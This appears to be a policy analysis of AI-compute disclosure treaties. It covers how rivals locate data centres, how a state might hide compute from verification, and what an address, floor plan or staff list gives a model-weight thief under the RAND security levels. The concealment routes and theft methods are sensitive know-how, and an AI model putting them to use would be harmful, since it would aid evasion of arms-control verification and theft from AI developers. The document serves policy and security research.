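The same satellites pass over both countries, but American companies leave a much longer paper trail. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an operator normally needs an air quality permit, and many local governments post applications online. An application may give the address, the owner, the number of buildings and the capacity of every generator, and some include blueprints. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, reported finding 312 pages on the Stargate project in a Texas permit database, under the name Longhorn Data Center. Tax agreements, announcements by grid operators and reports to investors often provide the remaining details.

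Local opponents and journalists have also revealed details of American sites by observing them from the air, which nobody could safely do at Horinger. In Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre, critics commissioned a flight over the site at the end of March 2025. The photographs showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had permits for only 15, and public complaints led the company to remove the extra ones. The Global Investigative Journalism Network reported that the news outlet Floodlight used a drone with a thermal camera at another xAI site, in Mississippi, to show that more than a dozen turbines were running without permits.

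American developers try to keep their projects secret by applying for permits through companies with unfamiliar names. They also often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents may not learn who is behind a project until it is almost settled. Lawmakers in several states have moved to limit such agreements. The main effect of these limits is to make the company's name and plans public months earlier, before there is anything for a satellite to photograph. The inside of the data hall and the customer contracts remain confidential.

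State and local governments publish permits under their own laws, for the benefit of nearby residents. Unless Congress overrode those laws, the federal government could not promise China in a treaty that the location of an American commercial site would stay confidential. China's government could make that promise about its own sites, although the Horinger case shows that even there a local office may publish a useful notice.

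### What an equal exchange would be worth

If both governments hand over the same kind of list, China probably reveals more than the United States. Suppose outsiders already know the sites of 80 per cent of American frontier compute and 40 per cent of Chinese, and each declaration raises the share to 95 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the direction of the difference is realistic. China learns the location of another 15 per cent of American compute, and the United States learns the location of another 55 per cent of Chinese compute. If each known site can be disabled with a 90 per cent chance of success, then by the first formula for delay, China could impose about 0.7 years more delay than before, and the United States about 1.6.

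A Chinese negotiator could fairly object that China is giving up more than twice as much as the United States. An American could reply that the United States has been publishing this information for years and getting little back, and that the exchange would leave both sides equally exposed. Both arguments are sound, but they rest on different ideas of equality, one about what each side gives up and the other about how exposed each side ends up. MAIM depends on equal exposure, because each government has to believe that it could disable the other's projects, but a government deciding whether to sign will look at what each side gives up.

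Spy satellites may narrow the gap. If American agencies already know where most large Chinese clusters are, Beijing would give up less by disclosing them than it appears to, though Washington would be reluctant to prove this by showing its images. China could also ask for more in return, such as facts that American permits leave out, especially who uses a building and for what.

The difference also affects how far each list can be trusted. If a US official left a large commercial site off a declaration, there is a good chance that a reporter, a neighbour or a permit database would expose the omission. A Chinese official who did the same would run much less risk of exposure, so the Chinese list would need to be checked against inspections or chip records to be as credible as the American one.

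A list that covered only sites in a country's own territory could omit compute that its companies depend on, which further complicates the comparison. Chinese firms rent chips abroad, and one of the five largest sites by power in Epoch AI's database is in Johor Bahru, Malaysia.

### Could a country hide a large site?

Hendrycks and other advocates of MAIM have argued that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. The evidence supports them for very large above-ground sites whose owners make no effort to hide them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* pointed out that a gigawatt site needs conspicuous cooling and thousands of construction workers from many firms, so keeping it secret would be much harder than the common comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. The claim about satellites is weaker for smaller sites, and weaker still if a government tries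 to conceal them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, contains an estimate of where detection starts to fail:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
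| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Small packaged units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Ten thousand H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A row of towers beside such a small building is therefore suspicious. A building with a tenth of the compute needs no cooling towers and looks like a supermarket.

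The main test of this threshold is an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that the threshold depends on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Searching a whole country could also produce many false alarms, even with a high recognition rate. If a classifier checked a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have a thousand false alarms to investigate.

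Because detection depends on power, the amount of compute that escapes notice varies with the chips. Each H100-equivalent takes about 0.8 kilowatts of IT power at Abilene and, by Epoch AI's figures, 2.1 kilowatts at Horinger. A 10-megawatt site could therefore hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents with Abilene's newer Nvidia chips but fewer than 5,000 with Horinger's Huawei chips. China would find it easier to hide a site full of American chips, some of which reach it through smuggling. Epoch AI mentions press reports suggesting that one Singaporean cloud company's data centres in Malaysia hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. As chips improve, more compute will fit below any given limit on power.

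These amounts are small beside Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, but large by the standards of a few years ago. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 older chips, equivalent to roughly 8,000 H100s. A site near the limit of detection could repeat that training run, and could do considerably more with today's methods, but it could not keep pace with a project that has a hundred times as many chips.

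### Factories, mines and the seabed

One way for a government to hide a site is to put it inside an ordinary industrial facility. Power companies can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and chip factories draw power just as steadily. So do cryptocurrency mines, of which US officials have counted 137 with a combined capacity of over 10 gigawatts. A cluster in an old smelter could use the existing supply without noticeably changing demand.

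A rival could also know the location of some AI sites and still mistake them for ordinary cloud data centres that host websites. Standard Amazon buildings show no obvious cooling fans from above, yet each can house tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

A government could also try to hide a project by splitting it among many sites. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. Split among 20 sites, they would draw about 6.5 megawatts at each, below the level at which Clymer's classifier worked. Training across distant sites is slower, however, and each extra site means more builders and suppliers who could reveal the project. Epoch expected legitimate developers to keep most training in single locations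 until about 2027 because they can build large enough campuses, but a government that wanted secrecy might accept slower training.

Underground sites are hidden from cameras but still need power and somewhere to release heat. Scher and Thiergart noted that naval reactors can supply up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state might not need the grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concluded that sealed vessels on the seabed could support training on 100,000 H100-equivalents, though only under demanding conditions. Heat would reveal them only in very shallow or calm water, so an observer would do better to watch the few firms that make such pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. Mines and excavated caverns would be much easier to maintain than seabed vessels, and the builder could pass off the digging as civil engineering. Cost is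 a weaker obstacle for a site a tenth the size of the world's largest supercomputer, which Hendrycks and his co-authors stressed would be expensive to bury.

Expectations of remote sensing have fallen as researchers have looked more closely at concealment. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, called infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centres. Two years later *How to Catch a GPU* concluded that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. It also uses production figures to set a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Of 20.2 million AI chips made, researchers can trace 15.7 million to an owner and could probably trace most of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That limit is not very reassuring,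 but a hider would have to gather nearly every untraced chip in the world to reach it.

How long a site could stay hidden depends partly on how the owner builds it. At Horinger, 20 months passed between the clearing of the land and the first sign that a building was running, so satellites had many chances to photograph the work. xAI reportedly set up its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, inside an existing factory. A secret project built the same way would reveal little in satellite images.

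The number of people involved may matter more. About 3,000 workers were on site at Abilene in July 2025. If each of 3,000 workers at a secret site independently had a one in 1,000 chance per year of exposing it, the site would have only a 5 per cent chance of staying secret for a year. At one in 10,000, the chance would be 74 per cent. The true rate is unknown and probably differs between countries, since workers who fear prison talk less and many builders would not know what the building was for.

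### What the images do not show

If outsiders have already found a large site, the first new thing they would learn from a declaration is who the tenant is. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for a particular building are often secret. Even where Google owns the chips, outsiders may not be sure who uses them. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. A rival that wants to threaten one developer's project may therefore know about every large building in the country but not which ones that developer uses.

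Images do not reveal the workload either. Moving fans and water vapour show only that computers are running. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggested that power measurements might distinguish AI development from everyday use. That would take a continuous record from a meter, which occasional photographs cannot provide.

Outsiders also rely on sales records and guesswork to estimate the type and number of chips, as at Horinger. A half-empty hall may have the same cooling equipment on its roof as a full one. Cars outside show that people are at work, but not how many are inside at night.

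As for the model weights, nothing about the exterior of a building changes when someone copies a model into it or out of it.

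## What a thief gains from an address, a floor plan or a staff list

Someone who wants to copy a model needs different facts about a site than someone who wants to bomb it. Many thieves need no facts about the building, because they work through the company's networks or employees. The risk of disclosing a fact therefore depends on which methods of theft it makes easier and whether the host has already blocked the others.

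### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

Most discussion of the subject starts from the list of attacks in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and specialists from national security agencies, and describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories. Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods, though usually to steal something other than an AI model.

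The researchers then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the type of attacker each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some measures for buildings and staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | The ordinary security of a cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guards and a log of visitors |
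| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Two locked doors or checkpoints on every path to the machines; background checks |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | No phones or laptops near the machines; secrecy about how the company protects the weights |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Armed guards; nobody alone with the machines; personal protection for key staff |

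In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presented an SL5 design for sites that run finished models, and concluded that operators could build it with proven technology if they accepted fixed software, few outside connections and tight limits on who may enter.

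### The draft standard for SL5

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) covers training and research as well. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together engineers from AI companies, data-centre firms and government. The aim is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft defines the adversary as the equivalent of 1,000 experts whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

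Under the draft, work on a protected model takes place on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. Within that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", closed groups of machines that run only approved code. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, but the task force has not yet decided whether it needs its own racks, room or building. A physical limit on bandwidth stops anyone from sending the weights out over a cable, so large transfers between enclaves require encrypted drives.

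Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may make it infeasible to train a model across distant sites. A rival that relies on the threat of a strike would welcome that, because a company that guarded its weights this way would have to concentrate its training chips in a few places. The rule also makes each declared address more important to an attacker, though not much more useful to a thief.

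The draft also sorts employees into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter a secured area without an escort, and two of them must be there at all times. The company rescreens them every 13 months, and people at the lowest level every 18 months. Employees at the middle level and above report their foreign contacts, and at the next level they also give notice of travel. The task force doubts that a private company can vet people well enough against such an adversary, and thinks governments may have to help.

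An SL5 site is supposed to keep working under attack, which conflicts with the purpose of a vulnerability agreement. But the draft's building rules depend on whether the operator is mainly worried about the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage and other threats. A government that had agreed to leave its projects open to attack could ask its companies to follow only the rules against theft. The two sets of rules would overlap a good deal, since walls that keep out a thief also keep out a saboteur on foot, but neither set would protect a site from a missile.

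American standards so far give negotiators little guidance on what to withhold. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the US standards agency NIST, covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, building, power and cooling controls, supply chain and personnel to a related initiative.

### Which routes run through the site

RAND did not sort its 38 routes by the facts a thief would need, but its descriptions make a rough sorting possible:

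| Category (number of routes) | Address | Layout | Names and roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | No help | No help | A little |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | No help | No help | A lot |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | No help | No help | A little |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | A little | Some | Some |
| Attacks specific to AI (5) | No help | No help | No help |
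| Eavesdropping, signal leaks and air-gapped networks (3) | Some | A lot | Some |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | A lot | A lot | Some |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | A little | A little | Some |
| Human intelligence (5) | A little | No help | A lot |

None of the three kinds of information helps much with 13 of the 38 routes. For example, a rival can put millions of questions to a public model and train its own model on the answers without knowing which country the computers are in. The address matters mainly in two categories, which contain ten routes in total, and even there a thief may prefer to break into an employee's home or hotel room.

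These ratings change as a company improves its network security. A floor plan is nearly worthless to a thief who can get in over the internet. Once the company cuts the machines off from outside networks, someone has to physically carry something in or out. RAND cites a count of 17 malicious programs that used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years, all of them probably the work of states. One expert told the researchers that classified networks meant to be isolated were accidentally connected to outside networks about 300 times a year. A host that builds to SL5 should therefore guard its plans and staff records more closely than before, because its most determined adversaries will have fewer other ways in.

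### The address

None of the measures RAND lists for its five security levels, even SL5, involves hiding a building's location. The guards, doors and alarms are there to stop someone who has already found the site. An operator that relied on a secret address would have a weak defence by RAND's standards.

Keeping a site's location secret also protects against fewer people than it seems to. Major states can search for sites by satellite, and private researchers have put nearly half of the world's AI compute on public maps. Criminals and terrorists can find the mapped sites online. Secrecy still helps hide smaller, unpublished sites from groups that cannot search a country by satellite.

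Criminals who find a site may want the machines more than the model. RAND describes a robbery at a Chicago data centre, the fourth break-in there in two years, in which thieves incapacitated a guard and took server equipment worth thousands of dollars. AI chips can sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so the location of a lightly guarded site is valuable to thieves. Terrorists are more likely to want to wreck a site than to copy what is in it, and the Iranian strikes in the Gulf showed that an attacker can wreck one with little more than its address.

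A foreign intelligence service gains more from learning what is inside each building than from learning its address. Suppose a country has 50 known sites and its leading developer keeps its best model at five of them. A spy who picks a site at random will be wrong nine times out of ten, and a list that names each building's tenant removes most of that uncertainty. But a rival government also needs the tenant's name to threaten one project and leave the others alone. Deciding whether to disclose the tenant's name is therefore harder than deciding whether to disclose the address.

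An address can also lead a spy to other information. Someone watching the gate can note number plates, contractors' vans and the hours when shifts change. In 2008 malware entered US Defense Department networks from a USB device found in a car park at a base in the Middle East. Strangers are easier to notice at a remote site, but the staff may all use the same few hotels and bars. A host can reduce these risks with guards and training, which it would need even if nobody published the address, because local people know where the site is.

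### The floor plan

A capable state learns little from a drawing of a data centre's exterior that it has not already seen in its satellite images. An interior plan, however, shows where the sensitive machines are, how to reach them and what is on the other side of each wall.

At SL3, every path from a public area to the machines must have at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints. An intruder with a floor plan would start by looking for a path that the designer overlooked. Guards' routes are just as useful to an intruder, and documents describing them are easily lost. In 2017, a Heathrow Airport employee dropped a USB stick containing the locations of security cameras, details of patrols and plans for protecting the Queen in a London street.

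To choose a spot for a receiver, an eavesdropper has to know where the right room is to within a few metres, and what walls are in the way. Computers give off faint radio signals, sounds and changes in power use that can reveal what they are processing. RAND mentions researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment costing about $3,000. Many experts think a whole model is far too large to collect this way. But a key is tiny, and a thief who has already copied an encrypted model needs only the key to read it. SL4 therefore forbids operators to put these computers near windows, or near thin walls shared with an untrusted neighbour.

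Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705 sets the US rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence, and Thiergart and colleagues adapt part of it for AI sites. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with sound insulation, shielding against radio signals and, normally, no windows. Cables that carry traffic from a weight enclave out of the secured area must run through hardened, alarmed conduits. When an alarm sounds, guards must arrive within five minutes if protected material lies open in the room, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers.

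Every pipe, duct and cable that passes through the barrier is a possible weak point, and an AI hall needs many of them for power and cooling. A detailed plan shows where each one is. The specifications that accompany ICD 705 therefore protect the drawings as well as the finished room. Under these specifications, the construction work must have a security plan, and project staff should not mark on planning documents which rooms will be secure. A leaked plan can stay useful to a thief for years because walls and cooling mains, unlike guard posts, generally stay where they are for the life of the building.

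Commercial data centres do not usually guard their floor plans closely. Thousands of builders may see parts of the plans, and some American permit applications already include blueprints. The layouts of many existing sites are therefore less secret than their owners would like. A host that wants to keep future layouts confidential would have to restrict the drawings before it applies for a permit.

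### The staff list

A list of names and roles is the most useful of the three to a thief, because it shows whom to approach. RAND suggests that at SL3 only 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Suppose a company employs 3,000 people, including those 20, and each would have a 2 per cent chance of giving in to a bribe or a threat.

A recruiter who approaches 20 employees at random will, on average, reach 0.13 people who can copy the model, and has about a 0.3 per cent chance of success. A recruiter who has the list can approach the 20 people who can copy the model. If each has a 2 per cent chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent. If copying needs the approval of two of these people, as the SL5 draft suggests for sensitive operations, the chance that at least two give in is about 6 per cent. These figures are invented, real recruiters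 don't choose at random, and one refusal may alert the company. But the example shows why roles matter more than names alone, and why a host should not let anyone copy a model without a second person's approval.

Experts whom RAND consulted estimated that a single attempt at bribery or extortion by the most capable criminal groups would have a 60 to 80 per cent chance of helping an attacker get closer to the weights. They put the chance above 80 per cent for a top-priority state operation. Those estimates are for an ordinary technology company with only SL1 defences, so a well-guarded AI project should resist such attempts better.

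Recruiters can win over loyal people by hiding whom they work for. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help someone posing as a campaigner for a slowdown, and one who wants more openness might confide in someone posing as a journalist. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her opposition to US policy in Central America, and she spied inside American intelligence for well over a decade. Recruiters can also ask an employee for a small favour, such as a copy of a harmless file, and then threaten to report the employee for it, or threaten the employee's family if they have a home address.

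Names and roles help hackers too, because a message that appears to come from the colleague who approves system changes is more convincing than one from a stranger. A foreign intelligence service can use job descriptions to train an agent who will later apply for a post. People who don't work for the AI company may also be worth targeting. The planners of the Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium plant reportedly set up several front companies to get one mechanic inside. A list of the firms that clean a site or service its cooling system is therefore nearly as sensitive as a list of its employees.

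Even perfect protection of the weights would leave researchers' knowledge exposed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from RAND, identified 44 routes to the methods and design know-how behind AI systems. Someone can pass on one of these ideas in a short conversation or a few lines of code. The study recommends compartmentalisation, which means limiting who knows a complete idea and keeping projects apart. Most people with this knowledge work in offices, so a declaration about data centres would have no reason to name them.

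Much information about AI staff is already public. Researchers sign their papers, and engineers describe their jobs on professional networking sites. Outsiders find it much harder to learn which technician can open an enclave, who holds the encryption keys and who is on duty on a given night. An official list would give a rival those details, and the rival could rely on their accuracy.

A headcount is much less revealing. If a site reports 400 people by day and 40 by night, a spy learns roughly how large the operation is, and could tell from several years of figures when it is growing, but still has nobody to approach. The risk rises if the host divides the total into small groups. Knowing that there are four guards at night would help someone plan a break-in, and knowing that there are two people in the secured area would tell them how many they had to corrupt or overpower.

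### What known thieves used

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-documented recent theft of AI secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

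A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit China's government or knew that he would, but let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding is appealing. That month the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

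Ding needed no address or floor plan, because his job gave him access to the documents. He did not need much skill either. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet it went on for about a year. The case supports the view that people with access are a greater danger than knowledge of buildings. It is weaker evidence about staff lists, since the first start-up appears to have courted him much as any employer might. The case also involved the theft of designs rather than model weights.

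Two other accusations from 2025 also involve methods that don't require knowing anything about a data centre. In January OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, which anyone with an account could collect from anywhere. In August xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential files about its Grok models in July, shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI.

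Public cases are a biased sample, though. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. Court cases mostly involve employees who leave traces on company systems. An agent who used a floor plan to plant a device and was never caught would not appear in the public record.

The US Army hid its wartime laboratory at Los Alamos more thoroughly than any AI company has hidden a site. From 1943 it kept the atomic bomb laboratory's existence secret, gave residents a single post office box in Santa Fe as their address, and censored their mail. The Soviet Union still obtained details of the plutonium bomb from the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. Fuchs had begun passing secrets in Britain in 1941, years before he reached New Mexico, and Hall approached Soviet contacts himself while on leave in New York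 in 1944. We can't know whether the secret address kept saboteurs away, but it did not stop these two insiders. A secret staff list would not have stopped them either, because both had offered their services.

### Is secrecy a real defence?

Security engineers distrust any protection that fails as soon as an attacker learns how it works, and call it "security through obscurity". The principle goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A building's layout is much harder to change than a stolen key, and far more people know it, including builders, inspectors and cleaners. Secrecy also keeps out well-meaning experts who might spot a fault, and it can tempt a company to put off repairs because it believes nobody will find the fault.

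RAND's advice largely follows this principle. It says that companies at SL3 and above should hire outside teams to attack their systems, and give those teams the design, the code and an employee's credentials. SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight, and each layer must hold even if all the others fail. A secret floor plan cannot count as one of these layers, because it stops nobody who has a copy. RAND has also published a design for an SL5 data centre, which suggests that its researchers did not expect the safety of such a site to depend on hiding the basic architecture.

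Yet under the same advice, companies at SL4 should treat details of how they protect the weights as sensitive, and run some monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. The reason is that an intruder who lacks such details needs more time. Suppose guards arrive five minutes after an alarm, and an intruder who knows the way can break through the doors to the machines in four. That intruder reaches the machines before the guards arrive, but one who loses another three minutes in the wrong corridors does not. If the doors alone take ten minutes to break through, the guards arrive first in both cases, and keeping the floor plan secret makes no difference.

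A floor plan can also weaken several defences at once, because the same drawing may show the doors, the cameras and the cables. If an intruder has a 20 per cent chance of getting past each of four independent layers, he will get past all four about once in 625 attempts. If the plan raises each chance to 30 per cent, he will succeed about once in 123. Losing the plan therefore makes a break-in about five times as likely to succeed, even though its secrecy was not one of the four layers.

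The reply is convincing for interior layouts and staff roles, as long as the host designs its defences assuming that both will eventually leak. It is much weaker for the address of a large site, which a thief can learn from satellite images or a neighbour. Its strength also depends on the adversary. A state that can spend $1 billion on an operation may well buy the plans from a contractor, so keeping them secret might gain the host some months and force the thief to risk exposure. Disclosing the plans to that state in a declaration would save it the time and the risk, but would barely improve its ability to hit the building with a missile.

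### How nuclear plants divide the information

American law already treats the location of a nuclear power plant separately from its security layout. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, publishes the location of every reactor. People who live within about ten miles receive emergency instructions, which would be hard to arrange if the location were secret.

Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission protect details of a nuclear plant's defences as "safeguards information". Under the Commission's regulations, this includes the security plan, the layout of the alarm system, patrol routes and schedules, the size and weapons of the guard force, and documents that identify the equipment a saboteur would most want to reach. The information is not classified, and private companies hold most of it. People may see it only if they need it for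 their work and, with some exceptions, have passed a background check that includes fingerprinting. Unauthorised disclosure can lead to civil and criminal penalties.

For drawings and alarm layouts, the regulations protect features that are "not easily discernible by members of the public". A drafter could apply the same test to an AI site. The host could then disclose the fence, the roofs and the outdoor cooling units, which the public can easily see, and withhold the position of the weight enclave, the camera wiring and the guards' routes.

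These rules have applied since the early 1980s, and the public addresses have not forced plant operators to reveal their security plans. The comparison is limited because nuclear fuel is heavy, radioactive and noticeable when missing, while a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so one successful intrusion may do lasting harm. American penalties also deter American employees and contractors, but they would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service that received a declaration.

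The nuclear rules protect the size of the guard force. A host that followed them could report its headcount as a single rounded total for everyone on site, so that a rival could not work out how many guards were on duty.

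## Deciding how much to disclose

When a government discloses a fact about its AI sites, its rival can use that fact to check on the sites, threaten them and sometimes steal from them. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) modelled a similar problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* to explain why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, although both sides would save money by doing so. They concluded that inspectors who can tell whether a state is cheating often also learn how to defeat that state.

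### Enough openness, but not too much

In the model, state B might build new weapons, and state A wants to prevent this. They bargain in rounds over something both want. In each round, A either attacks or offers B a share. B decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can still secretly invest in weapons. The investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If the investment fails, A detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher when B allows monitoring.

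Under a deal, A makes B better offers as long as B does not arm, and stops if it catches B cheating. B keeps to the deal if

*d* × [*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *d* × *λ* × *G* − *k*.

Here *S* is the surplus the deal creates by avoiding a conflict, *G* is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and *d* is the weight of the next round's payoffs relative to this round's. The left side is the reward B could lose, multiplied by the chance that A finds out. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating.

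Suppose *d* is 0.95, so that a prize worth 1 in every round is worth 20 over all rounds. A war now would give A 12 and B 6, and destroy the remaining 2. Investing in new weapons costs B 0.2 and succeeds one time in ten. With the weapons, B could get 14. Then *S* is 2, *G* is 8, and A must be able to detect at least 22 per cent of failed attempts. If B could get 18 with the weapons, A would have to detect at least 44 per cent.

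B can offer more openness to reach that minimum, but openness may also improve A's prospects in a war. If it improves them too much, A does better by attacking than by keeping the deal. With the first set of numbers, openness can raise A's wartime payoff from 12 to at most about 13.4 without ruling out a deal. Any rise also increases the detection A needs, because it leaves less surplus to reward B. If no level of openness meets both conditions, A and B cannot make a deal, even though both would prefer one. Coe and Vaynman found similar results when both states can arm.

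In the model, if openness had no military side effects, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could open up enough for A to be almost certain to catch any cheating.

Iraq is their starkest case. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors could not rule out hidden weapons without access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was then supporting attempts to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to these places, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons.

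Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could hardly miss a battleship under construction. They failed to limit aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian to military models and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed its low military stocks, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

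A large data centre, like a battleship, takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. Outsiders cannot easily classify the work its chips do, just as they cannot easily classify the output of an aircraft factory. Rivals should therefore find it easier to agree on a list of large sites than on limits to what happens inside them.

### Exposure as the purpose

Coe and Vaynman count the release of targeting information as one of the harms of inspection. Their model fits a vulnerability agreement less well, because each side discloses its sites partly so that the other can target them. One of their remedies is a neutral monitor who reports only whether a state is complying. That would protect an AI site's secrets, but it would also deny the rival the coordinates it needs to threaten the site.

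The upper limit on openness still applies to anything a site houses besides the AI project. If a campus also runs an air force's planning software, a list that reveals the campus gives the rival a way to weaken the air force. As with the Iraqi security office, the problem is that two secrets are kept in one place. A host could move the military work elsewhere before it declares the site.

A simple sum can replace the original model. For each item of information that two rivals might exchange, the value to one of them is

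A side deciding how much to disclose can score each option as *a* × (added share of the rival's capacity it can threaten) − *b* × (added share of its own capacity the rival can threaten) − *c* × (added yearly chance that the rival steals its model).

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* express how much the state cares about each effect. If the exchange adds the same exposure *E* and the same theft risk *T* on both sides, it is worth making when

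*E* / *T* > *c* / (*a* − *b*).

This only works if *a* is greater than *b*, meaning that a state values its rival's exposure more than it minds its own. A state that fears losing the race probably does. One confident of winning may not, and then it has no reason to disclose anything, however low the risk of theft. It might still agree to disclose if it feared that its rival would lose control of an AI, or doubted that its own lead was secure.

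### Two states with twelve sites each

This example uses assumed numbers. Aldria and Belmar each have twelve AI sites of equal size, and each already knows the location of seven of the other's. An attacker that knows only a site's address can disable 70 per cent of the site's AI capacity on average, because some of the buildings hold ordinary servers and the attacker cannot hit every building. An attacker that also knows which buildings hold AI chips can disable 90 per cent.

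At the start, each state can therefore threaten about 41 per cent (7/12 × 70) of the other's capacity. Disclosing the five missing addresses would add 29 percentage points, and a list of the AI buildings would add another 20. Interior plans would help little with a missile strike, and staff names would help only with covert sabotage. The location of the weights would add almost nothing, because copies exist elsewhere.

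Suppose each state sets *a* at 1, *b* at 0.6 and *c* at 2. An item is then worth exchanging if it adds more than 2 / (1 − 0.6) = 5 points of threatened capacity for each point of theft risk.

| Item (all figures assumed) | Added capacity a rival could threaten (points) | Added yearly chance of theft (points) | First divided by second | Value to each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 29 | 0.5 | 58 | +10.7 |
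| Which buildings hold AI chips | 20 | 1 | 20 | +6.0 |
| *Line: 5* | | | | |
| Interior plan | 2 | 2 | 1 | −3.2 |
| Staff names | 2 | 6 | 0.3 | −11.2 |
| Location of weights | 0.5 | 4 | 0.1 | −7.8 |

The two states should exchange addresses and the list of AI buildings, and keep the rest secret. The order matters a little, because exchanging building lists for only the seven known sites would add 12 points instead of 20.

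### What would change the answer

The two states should withhold the last three items unless the theft risk falls sharply. An interior plan would be worth exchanging only if its theft risk fell from 2 points to below 0.4, and the other two items would need even larger reductions. If the sites were buried, however, an attacker might need the plan to find the computers. If that raised the plan's benefit from 2 points to 12, its ratio of benefit to theft risk would rise to 6, and the two states should exchange it. A ban on bunkers would therefore also help keep interior plans confidential.

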